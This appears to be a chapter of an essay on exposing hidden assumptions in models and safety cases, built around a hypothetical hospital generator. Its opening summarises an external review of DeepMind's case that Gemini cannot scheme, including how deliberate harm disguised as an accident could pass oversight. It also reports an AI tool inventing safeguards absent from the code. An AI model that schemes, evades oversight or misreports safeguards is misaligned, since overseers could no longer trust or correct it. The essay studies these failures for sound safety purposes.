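Participants in the reading experiments worked alone for about an hour and could not investigate anything. A real audit can take longer and look beyond the text. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes one such audit, of a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that Gemini could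 not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

DeepMind argued that a scheming AI would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. According to DeepMind, tests showed that Gemini lacked one or the other.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in all. For some, it was their first safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification of the main claim before they started and comments on a draft at the end. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural bias towards their own argument.

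Much of what the reviewers found was that information was missing. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the paper, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition (for instance, losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths). The case did not specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean one research team or a company with about 185,000 employees that runs Search, Android and Chrome. The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to release Gemini or had written it as research.

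The reviewers also found an assumption that much of the argument depended on. DeepMind reasoned that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind described its support for this as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. They offered two counterexamples: the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the Knight Capital incident of 2012, in which a bad software release lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold, so it is a weaker counterexample than they suggest, but the CrowdStrike outage exceeds the threshold, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. Neither incident involved stealth, and if an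 accident can get through ordinary checks, a deliberate act that looks like an accident presumably can too.

DeepMind's tests supported the narrow claim that Gemini performed poorly on the tasks tested. The reviewers rated the evidence weak for the broader claim that Gemini lacked dangerous abilities in real use. Two of them tried to put the strength of the evidence into numbers by estimating how much more likely the test results were if the claim was true than if it was false. They found this useful for their own thinking, but they had to choose the likelihoods themselves, and these were so subjective that the paper gives only verbal ratings.

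This is the best evidence here that people can find unstated assumptions in a written argument. However, the reviewers held the case to the standard for a real deployment decision, which may be unfair to a research paper, and nobody knows how many problems they missed, because there is no list of the true flaws to check against. The case was also prose with a diagram-like structure, not a formal model. DeepMind had set out its argument unusually clearly, as the reviewers acknowledged, which is probably why they could find the weak premise at all.

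They also built their own account of how things might go wrong and compared it with the developer's, which the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment could not do. A reviewer could discover the hospital's fuel tank this way, because a list of every way a hospital can lose power would include running out of fuel. A reviewer who started from the generator code would check only the lines that are there.

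The difficulty is how much time such a review takes. An assumption register, a list of assumptions kept alongside the model, would have saved the reviewers some work, but they still expect a thorough review to need people with varied expertise. AI systems can write world models in minutes, but reviewing the 135 AI-written game models that Djaffal and colleagues collected would have taken 45 person-years if each had needed a review of this size. AI auditors are much cheaper, though the one that Bertran and colleagues used only narrowed the gap between analysts with different instructions.

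### Showing the options that an AI did not take

An easier way to help reviewers is to show them the alternatives. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) begins with the example of a teacher who asks an AI agent what it would cost to take 50 children to an aquarium. The teacher checks the price against the website, confirms that it fits the budget and tells the agent to buy the tickets. At the door there is a surcharge, because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The teacher had checked every step the agent took, but had no reason to think about the steps it could have taken instead.

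The researchers tested a display that shows those other steps. They recruited 48 people with a moderate knowledge of statistics and gave each person two questions with real data, such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Participants recorded what they believed and how sure they were, looked at results from an AI data analyst, and then recorded their beliefs again. They saw a single analysis for one question and three or nine analyses side by side for the other, with a grid that marked the choices used in each. All the analyses were defensible, but their results ranged from negative to positive.

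The main measure was the weight people gave to an extreme result, which is how far they moved towards it as a share of its distance from their starting belief. If a hospital manager first put the chance of a blackout at 5 in 10,000, saw a certificate for 1 in 10,000 and ended at 2 in 10,000, the weight would be 0.75.

Seeing several analyses lowered this weight by about 0.28 on average and left people closer to the middle of the range of results. They also spent over two minutes longer on the material and found it harder work. Nine analyses lowered the weight only slightly more than three did, and that difference was uncertain. Participants also reported slightly less productive mental effort with nine, so three well-chosen alternatives may be enough for a hospital board.

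Participants seldom thought of alternatives on their own. When asked what they would try next, only six suggested a specific different method or variable, and ten more said vaguely that they would change the method or a variable. One said they were too rusty to come up with suitable methods. This fits the reading experiments, in which people judged what they were shown.

The display had less effect on people's sense of uncertainty. Although they saw analyses that pointed in opposite directions, their stated range of plausible answers hardly widened. Four participants tried to work out which analysis was correct, and one of them chose the analysis that best matched what they already believed. A board that sees the blackout chance under three priors (0.9, 5.0 and 9.8 in 10,000) might likewise choose the prior under which the schedule passes, and feel better informed for having seen the others.

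The size of the benefit also depends on the comparison, which was always with the most extreme single analysis in the set. The researchers chose it on purpose to see how strongly one defensible result could mislead. A typical single analysis would mislead people less, so the display would have less to correct. The participants were novices, and the researchers departed from their registered plan by removing some outlying answers.

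For a hospital, though, the main limitation is that expert analysts had already worked out the defensible choices for these datasets, and the AI only carried them out. Someone would have to work out the choices for the generators too. If the AI system that left out the fuel tank also drew up the alternatives, the board could compare nine blackout probabilities, all calculated as if the fuel never runs out.

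## Procedures that bring modelling judgments into the open

A hospital board needs ways to find the judgments in a model without relying on its author to point them out. Environmental scientists, engineers and statisticians have developed several procedures for this, and seven of them make a sensible sequence. A builder can follow the sequence while writing the model, and an auditor can follow it afterwards, though with more difficulty and less information.

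All seven steps miss some problems, and a step that has missed one usually looks the same as a step that had none to find. The last column lists signs that should worry an auditor.

| Step | What it reveals | What it misses | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of choices | Options the modeller considered and dropped | Choices nobody noticed making | All the entries carry the same date, just before certification |
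| Scoring the assumptions | Important assumptions with weak support | Whatever the people in the room know nothing about | A different group picks a different list |
| Sensitivity analysis | The few inputs that drive the result | Errors in the model's structure | Real observations fall outside the computed range |
| Multiverse analysis | Combinations of choices that change the verdict | Options missing from the list | Somebody quotes the share of approvals as a probability |
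| Rival models | Different ideas of what to represent | Blind spots that all the modellers share | The rivals read each other's drafts and then agree |
| Run-time monitoring | Errors that leave a trace in the data | Rare events and anything nobody measures | Years of silence about an assumption that no event has tested |
| Challenges from affected people | Harms the modellers never considered | People with no time or standing to object | No challenge has ever changed a model |

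### A register of choices

An assumption register should give more than the assumptions. For each choice it needs the options the modeller rejected, who decided, when and why, and what would overturn the decision. Part of the hospital's register might look like this:

| Choice | Rejected options | Who chose, and why | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators fail independently | A tenth of failures share a cause | The engineer, who had no time to trace the fuel lines | One tank feeding two or more machines |
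| Failure rate based on the maker's record | Uniform prior, Jeffreys prior | The engineer, after the schedule had failed under the uniform prior | A failed test start |
| Risk limit of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 | The board, on the engineer's advice | A decision by the patients' panel |
| One-hour time steps | One-minute steps | Nobody; it was the software's default | Any ward that a 20-minute blackout would harm |

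The engineer turned to the maker's record only after another prior had failed the schedule. A reader of the finished code could not know this, and an engineer who fills in the register from memory a month later will probably leave it out.

Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2005), in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*, a report for the Dutch environmental assessment agency, advise analysts to list their assumptions as they work, because anyone who does it later has to reconstruct them from documents and interviews. They also advise asking what else each assumption implies. The assumption that generators fail independently implies separate fuel tanks, separate batches of filters and a basement that never floods. A caretaker could confirm or deny each of these, but would have difficulty judging the original assumption.

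Ammann's plan for ARIA would automate some of the record-keeping. It calls for a store of models and proofs that keeps branches and dead ends as well as the successful path, so a reviewer could see which versions an AI system tried and dropped.

### Asking an AI system for its own list

When an AI system writes the model, the easiest way to get a register is to have the same system write it. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) presents and tests a tool that does this for ordinary computer programs. Wu counts something as an implicit assumption if the request does not state it, the code behaves as if it holds, and a different choice would also have satisfied the request but made the program behave differently. In Wu's main example, a user asks for a login system, and the resulting code scrambles passwords with MD5, an obsolete method that attackers can break, and keeps the list of logged-in users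 only in memory. The program works and would pass ordinary tests.

AssumptionMiner gives a language model the request and the code, and asks it to list every design decision that the request did not require, with a realistic alternative for each. The tool stores each decision with a reason, the alternatives, a severity rating and the lines of code involved. A developer can then change one decision, and the tool rewrites only the lines involved in that decision.

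Wu tested the tool on 180 short programming tasks with 676 assumptions, or two to five per task. The scores combine the share of real assumptions the tool found with the share of its findings that were real, and 1 is perfect. The best combination of open models scored 0.816 when a finding only had to identify the right kind of decision, such as one about error handling, and 0.66 when it had to identify the specific decision. Searching the programmers' comments scored only 0.225 on the easier measure. The tool still missed nearly a fifth of the assumptions on that measure, and did worst on the rare ones about security and storage.

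The models in the test date from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher. The answer key is harder to fix. GPT-4o wrote it, and two developers checked it for only a sixth of the tasks. They agreed that 110 of the 111 assumptions they saw were valid, which suggests that the listed assumptions are sound, but a model could not lose points for missing an assumption that GPT-4o never listed.

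Wu's account of the errors matters more to the hospital than the totals. The tool tended to miss decisions that no telltale word in the code marked, such as a single line that creates an empty list of users, which means the program saves nothing. A fuel tank left out of a model leaves even less to find. The tool also sometimes invented safeguards, such as login tokens that expire after an hour when the code had no expiry. Wu argues that a missed assumption is worse for a reviewer than a spurious one, which the reviewer can quickly reject. That seems wrong for safeguards, because a board that reads an invented "fuel level checked daily" will stop worrying about fuel.

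After AssumptionMiner's targeted edits to assumptions, 83.3% of the programs still compiled, compared with all of them when a model edited or rewrote the whole program. Most of the failures occurred because changing one decision broke code that depended on another. An engineer who changes one line of the hospital's register should therefore rerun the whole model.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, applied a similar idea to open-ended questions. Their system breaks an answer into the decisions behind it, checks that the options at each decision are distinct and complete, and adds any missing ones. They tuned it with one expert each from philosophy, poetry and the labelling of AI behaviour. The 15 people who tried it reported that it helped them see the decisions behind an answer. This is encouraging, but it is self-reported, and none of them had to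 find something missing from a formal world model.

### Scoring the assumptions

A register of any size needs sorting. Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen ask a group of people to score each important assumption on six points. As PBL, the Dutch environmental agency, sets them out, these are:

- whether limits of time, money or data forced the assumption
- how plausible it is
- how many alternatives there were
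- whether other experts would have made it
- whether the people affected would have made it
- how far it could reflect the analyst's own views and interests

A low score means that the assumption may depend heavily on who made it. The group separately estimates how much the assumption influences the result. An assumption with a low score and a strong influence is a weak link. The hospital's independence assumption would score low on nearly every point, since the engineer was short of time, the generators share a basement, and the certificate depends on the assumption. The one-hour time step would score better if the group did not know about the 20-minute blackout.

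Kloprogge and colleagues tried the method on two figures from a Dutch environmental forecast, one for the growing season and one for deaths and hospital admissions from ozone. Their lists had 23 and 24 assumptions. One group chose seven key assumptions through discussion. The other let each member nominate seven and kept all 14 that anyone had named. The second group's selection was longer largely because of this rule, so the choice of rule was itself a judgment that affected the result. Three people dropped out of the ozone group at the last minute, which left it without their expertise. Participants in both groups found it hard to say whether stakeholders would agree with an assumption, and some suggested inviting stakeholders to take part. The later article *A method for the analysis of assumptions in model-based environmental assessments* (2011) adds that outside reviewers can use the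 method too.

In *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) include this kind of scoring in a wider check called sensitivity auditing. Under its seven rules, the auditor should watch for mathematics used to impress, look for assumptions, look for uncertainty understated to make a result look firm, find the sensitive assumptions before critics do, aim for transparency, ask whether the model answers the right question, and vary all the assumptions together.

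Their best example of why to look for assumptions is an estimate by a Dutch government institute that power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, out of about 110. Other researchers found 35 assumptions in the calculation, some of which the institute had not stated in its report. In a workshop that included the institute's own experts, the most influential assumptions turned out to have the weakest support. The worst came from numbers the institute had borrowed from other fields, such as the relative risks that epidemiologists had pooled from several countries, rather than from its own model. The hospital's figure of 998 clean starts, which came from the maker, is a similar borrowed number. An auditor could copy it correctly into the model without asking how warm the factory was.

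### Finding the few choices that matter

Scoring relies on people's guesses about influence, while sensitivity analysis measures influence by changing the inputs and seeing how far the result moves. Saltelli and colleagues found that published analyses, even in leading journals, commonly change one input at a time, which can miss interactions between inputs. They borrow a comparison with testing the safety of a scaffold made of coupled ladders by shaking one ladder at a time.

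In the generator example, suppose the engineer starts with independent failures and a limit of 1 in 10,000, then tries each of the three priors from the earlier calculations. The schedule passes every time, so the choice of prior seems not to matter. But if a tenth of failures share a cause, the schedule passes under the maker's record and fails under the other two priors, so the result depends on the prior. An engineer who resets each input before changing the next will never see this, because they never change both assumptions together.

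Large models have too many inputs for every combination to be tested. CovidSim, the epidemic simulator from Imperial College London that helped turn British policy towards suppressing Covid-19 in 2020, has 940 inputs. Trying just two values of each in every combination would take about 10²⁸³ runs. In 2021 a group of computational scientists looked for the inputs that mattered to its results. With advice from the Imperial team, they set aside most of the 940, including many about vaccination that were not in use. They varied 60 in exploratory rounds and kept 19 for the final analysis, which took 3,000 runs for each of two policy scenarios.

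Three of the 19 parameters accounted for about half of the variation in predicted deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other: the time between becoming infected and becoming infectious, how much social distancing reduces contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolate. The last two depend mostly on how people behave rather than on the virus. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies*, a study of a different model, also traced most of the uncertainty to how governments would carry out a policy and how many people would follow it.

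The CovidSim analysis also showed that the model magnifies uncertainty in its inputs. The inputs varied by about 20% on average, and the predicted deaths by 61% in one scenario and 39% in the other. The forecast in Imperial's original report lay near the bottom of the likely range. But the actual deaths did not fit the computed range well in either scenario. The researchers had varied the model's numerical inputs but not its structure, and the epidemic probably began earlier than the model assumed. So the spread from a sensitivity analysis is better read as a minimum estimate of a model's uncertainty. The researchers also had to choose how widely to vary each input. They let one household contact rate vary by 20% and remarked that 15% would have been just as reasonable.

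Saltelli and colleagues quote the economist Edward Leamer's standard that a conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of answers is narrow enough to be useful. The answers for the hospital run from far below its limit to ten times above it.

### Eighteen verdicts

Multiverse analysis recomputes a result under every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results. For the hospital, the analysis combines two failure structures (independent failures, or a tenth of failures sharing a cause) with the three priors and three risk limits. The table uses the 100 clean starts and averages over the whole posterior.

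| Failure structure | Prior | Chance of a blackout, per 10,000 | Limit 1 in 1,000 | Limit 1 in 10,000 | Limit 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Uniform | 0.055 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Independent | Jeffreys | 0.018 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Independent | Maker's record | 0.000045 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A tenth share a cause | Uniform | 9.8 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A tenth share a cause | Jeffreys | 5.0 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
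| A tenth share a cause | Maker's record | 0.9 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| **Approvals** | | | **6 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **3 of 6** |

Thirteen of the 18 verdicts approve the schedule. The assumed failure structure affects the verdicts most. Switching from independent failures to a shared cause, with everything else the same, changes five of nine verdicts. Moving from the loosest limit to the strictest changes three of six, and replacing the maker's record with the uniform prior changes one of six.

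The engineer's decision to count verdicts affects which assumptions the board examines. If failures are independent, the choice of prior changes the chance of a blackout by a factor of more than 1,000, so a sensitivity analysis of that probability would rank the prior near the top. But no verdict in those rows depends on the prior, so the board has no reason to spend an evening on it.

The three choices also call for different people. The limit is a decision about how much risk patients should bear, and the prior is a belief, which more test starts would gradually settle. The failure structure depends largely on the plumbing, which someone can inspect. If the generators turn out to share nothing, the schedule passes under every prior and every limit in the table, so the other two choices don't need to be settled yet. But sharing nothing is a strong claim, since a flood could still disable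 generators with separate tanks. If the engineer replaces full independence with the 0.73% shared-cause figure for nuclear plants' diesels failing to start, two more verdicts change to failures and the number of passes falls to 11.

A board should not read 13 out of 18 as a 72% chance that the schedule is safe, because the combinations are not equally plausible and the count depends on the choices of whoever drew up the list. Adding a limit of 1 in 100, which no hospital should accept, would raise the count to 19 out of 24 without making any generator more reliable.

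### A number that two models shared

Economists have had a similar argument in public. In 2006 Nicholas Stern, reporting to the British government, called for deep and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. According to *Debating Climate Economics* (2019), Stern estimated the losses from unchecked climate change at 11% of world output, including health and environmental effects, and speculated that they could reach 20%. Most economists estimated much lower losses.

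The difference came largely from the discount rate, which sets how much a future loss counts today. Stern used 1.4% a year. At that rate, a loss of £1,000 in a century counts as about £249 now, whereas at 5% it counts as less than £8. The usual formula for the rate is *r* = δ + η*g*, where *g* is economic growth, η measures how much less an extra pound matters to richer people, and δ is the pure rate of time preference, which marks down the future simply for being later. John Q (2006), in *Sensitivity analysis*, pointed out that varying the inputs soon shows δ to be the crucial one. Stern had set δ close to zero.

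In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), Nordhaus judged that Stern's recommendations depended decisively on a near-zero time discount rate. In 2007 he published a direct test, in which he put Stern's discounting into DICE, his own model of the climate and the economy, and changed nothing else. The model's recommended carbon tax for 2015 rose from $35 to $360 a ton. Nordhaus was the best-known advocate of gradual cuts, but with Stern's discounting his model recommended something like Stern's policy.

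After that, arguing about whose model was better made little sense. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, agreed that Stern's formal analysis relied mainly on the low discount rate. He was sceptical of that rate, but argued that economists are much less sure of the right one than they suppose. Mityakov and Rühl (2009) objected that a near-zero rate discriminates against people alive now. Stern's defenders replied that any discount rate for public policy expresses a view about what generations owe each other. These arguments are about values, and economists have no special authority over most of them.

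Nordhaus could run the test without Stern's code because Stern had stated the rate and it meant the same thing in both models. The test was decisive because the rate mattered more than most of the other choices. CovidSim has no input that dominates in this way. Two hospitals could not swap their shared-cause figures if one counted failures to start and the other counted failures to run.

The exposure was also incomplete, because the dispute was never about δ alone. When Nordhaus kept δ near zero but raised η until the model matched market interest rates, the recommended tax fell almost to its original level. He thought the interest rates people actually pay should constrain the choice of these parameters, which is partly a factual claim. Saltelli and colleagues criticise both sides for taking very uncertain discount rates at face value over two centuries and for never properly varying all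 the assumptions together. In their view, both appeared to be using models to defend positions they already held.

### Building rival models

A multiverse analysis only combines the options on its list. Rival models can add options to that list if their builders start from their own account of what could go wrong, as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did.

Suppose each modeller has a 30% chance of thinking of the fuel tank. If five work independently, the chance that at least one thinks of it is 83%. If the five are copies of one AI system with the same blind spot, the chance stays close to 30%. The AI analysts in the experiments described earlier reached different answers from the same data, but variation between runs does not help if no run includes the tank.

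AssumptionMiner offers a little evidence for combining different AI systems. Wu combined two open models, one of which found more assumptions while the other invented fewer. Together they found 82% of the assumptions on the easier count, compared with 75% and 73% individually. Neither found the remaining 18%. For the hospital, a rival model written by the technician who refuels the generators would probably add more than a sixth AI system.

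When rival models disagree, it is usually better not to average them but to identify which difference between them produced the different verdicts, and add that difference to the register as a choice.

### Watching for observations that contradict the model

Some errors appear only after the certificate is in force. A run-time monitor can catch them, but somebody has to decide how large a departure from the model's predictions should trigger an alarm.

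Suppose the certificate relies on the maker's record, which implies that a generator fails about 1 start in 1,100. The hospital tests three generators weekly, which makes 156 starts a year. If the model is right, there is a 13% chance of at least one failure in a year. If the true rate is 1 in 100, about eleven times higher, the chance is 79%. If the model is right, a hospital that suspends the certificate at the first failure will do so needlessly about one year in eight. Waiting for two failures reduces false alarms to about one year in 110, but the hospital will then miss the higher failure rate in more than half of years. The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse, which is Rudner's question again.

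The shared tank is much harder to catch, because weekly tests of one machine at a time can't reveal it. The hospital could start all three together, but if a tenth of failures share a cause and each generator fails 1 time in 100, a complete failure would happen about once in 1,000 drills. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is lower than that would take about 58 years of weekly drills without a complete failure. It makes more sense to monitor the conditions that could stop all three, such as the fuel level and water in the diesel. The missing variable also causes a problem here, since a model without a fuel tank makes no prediction that a fuel gauge reading could contradict. The monitor should therefore also log observations that fit no variable, including the technician's note about the smell.

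Saltelli and colleagues describe a model of the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It had 286 sub-models and assumed that water seeps down through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Chlorine-36 from atomic bomb tests was then found at the depth of the store, which meant that water had reached it within decades, at about 3 metres a year. The model had treated the rock as uniform, but water was running through fissures. Varying the seepage rate within its assumed range would not have revealed this.

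Data can also agree with a wrong model for years. Before 2008, banks priced bundles of mortgages with a formula that estimated the chance of two borrowers defaulting together using data from a short period of rising house prices. Each month of few defaults seemed to confirm the formula. When prices fell, many borrowers defaulted together because the fall affected them all.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an architecture called black-box simplex, in which the verifier checks a couple of steps ahead that a simpler backup controller could still recover the situation, without having to show that the AI system's whole plan is safe. Before a technician dismantles one generator, for example, the verifier would confirm that the other two are assembled, fuelled and recently tested. Recoverability is still a claim about a model, but it is shorter and easier to inspect than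 a claim about the whole plan.

### Letting affected people contest the choices

PBL recommends that a model's results come with something like the leaflet in a packet of medicine, listing the key assumptions, the weak links, the alternatives and why the analysts chose as they did, and how well the result holds up. Patients would learn much more from this than from "no more than 1 in 10,000". Ammann adds that anyone who receives a proof from somebody else needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them, so a certificate for last year's generators should not be supplied with this year's.

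Giving people information changes little if they have no right to object, so the hospital also needs a rule for challenges. Anyone who would bear the risk could name an entry in the register and propose an alternative. The engineer would rerun the table, publish the outcome and add the challenge to the register. If any verdict changed, the board, not the engineer, would decide what to do. With 18 combinations, the rerun takes seconds, so modellers could not use the usual excuse that testing a challenge takes too long.

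Modellers may not welcome having their assumptions examined. Saltelli and colleagues mention an analysis of the costs of a large nuclear accident in which stakeholders saw a list of 30 calculation steps and assumptions. Many rejected the model as a guide to policy because they found its assumptions implausible or contentious. Leamer suspected that thorough sensitivity analyses are rare because "their honesty seems destructive". But people who reject a model after reading its assumptions have used the procedure properly, and the model's builders should have to answer their objections.

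A more serious worry is abuse. Tobacco companies spent decades exaggerating the uncertainty about smoking, and American industry used the same tactic to fight a stricter limit on workers' exposure to beryllium, a toxic metal. Saltelli and colleagues note that some critics saw American rules on the quality of government data as a way to slow regulators down in the name of transparency. Requiring challengers to name an alternative and show that it changes a verdict would stop most of this, because a call for more research does not supply an alternative that can be run.

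The same requirement would exclude a dialysis unit nurse, because all 18 verdicts concern total blackouts and none measures the risk to her patients. The rule needs an exception for people who object that the model leaves out the harm they care about, even though this will also let in some of the time-wasters.
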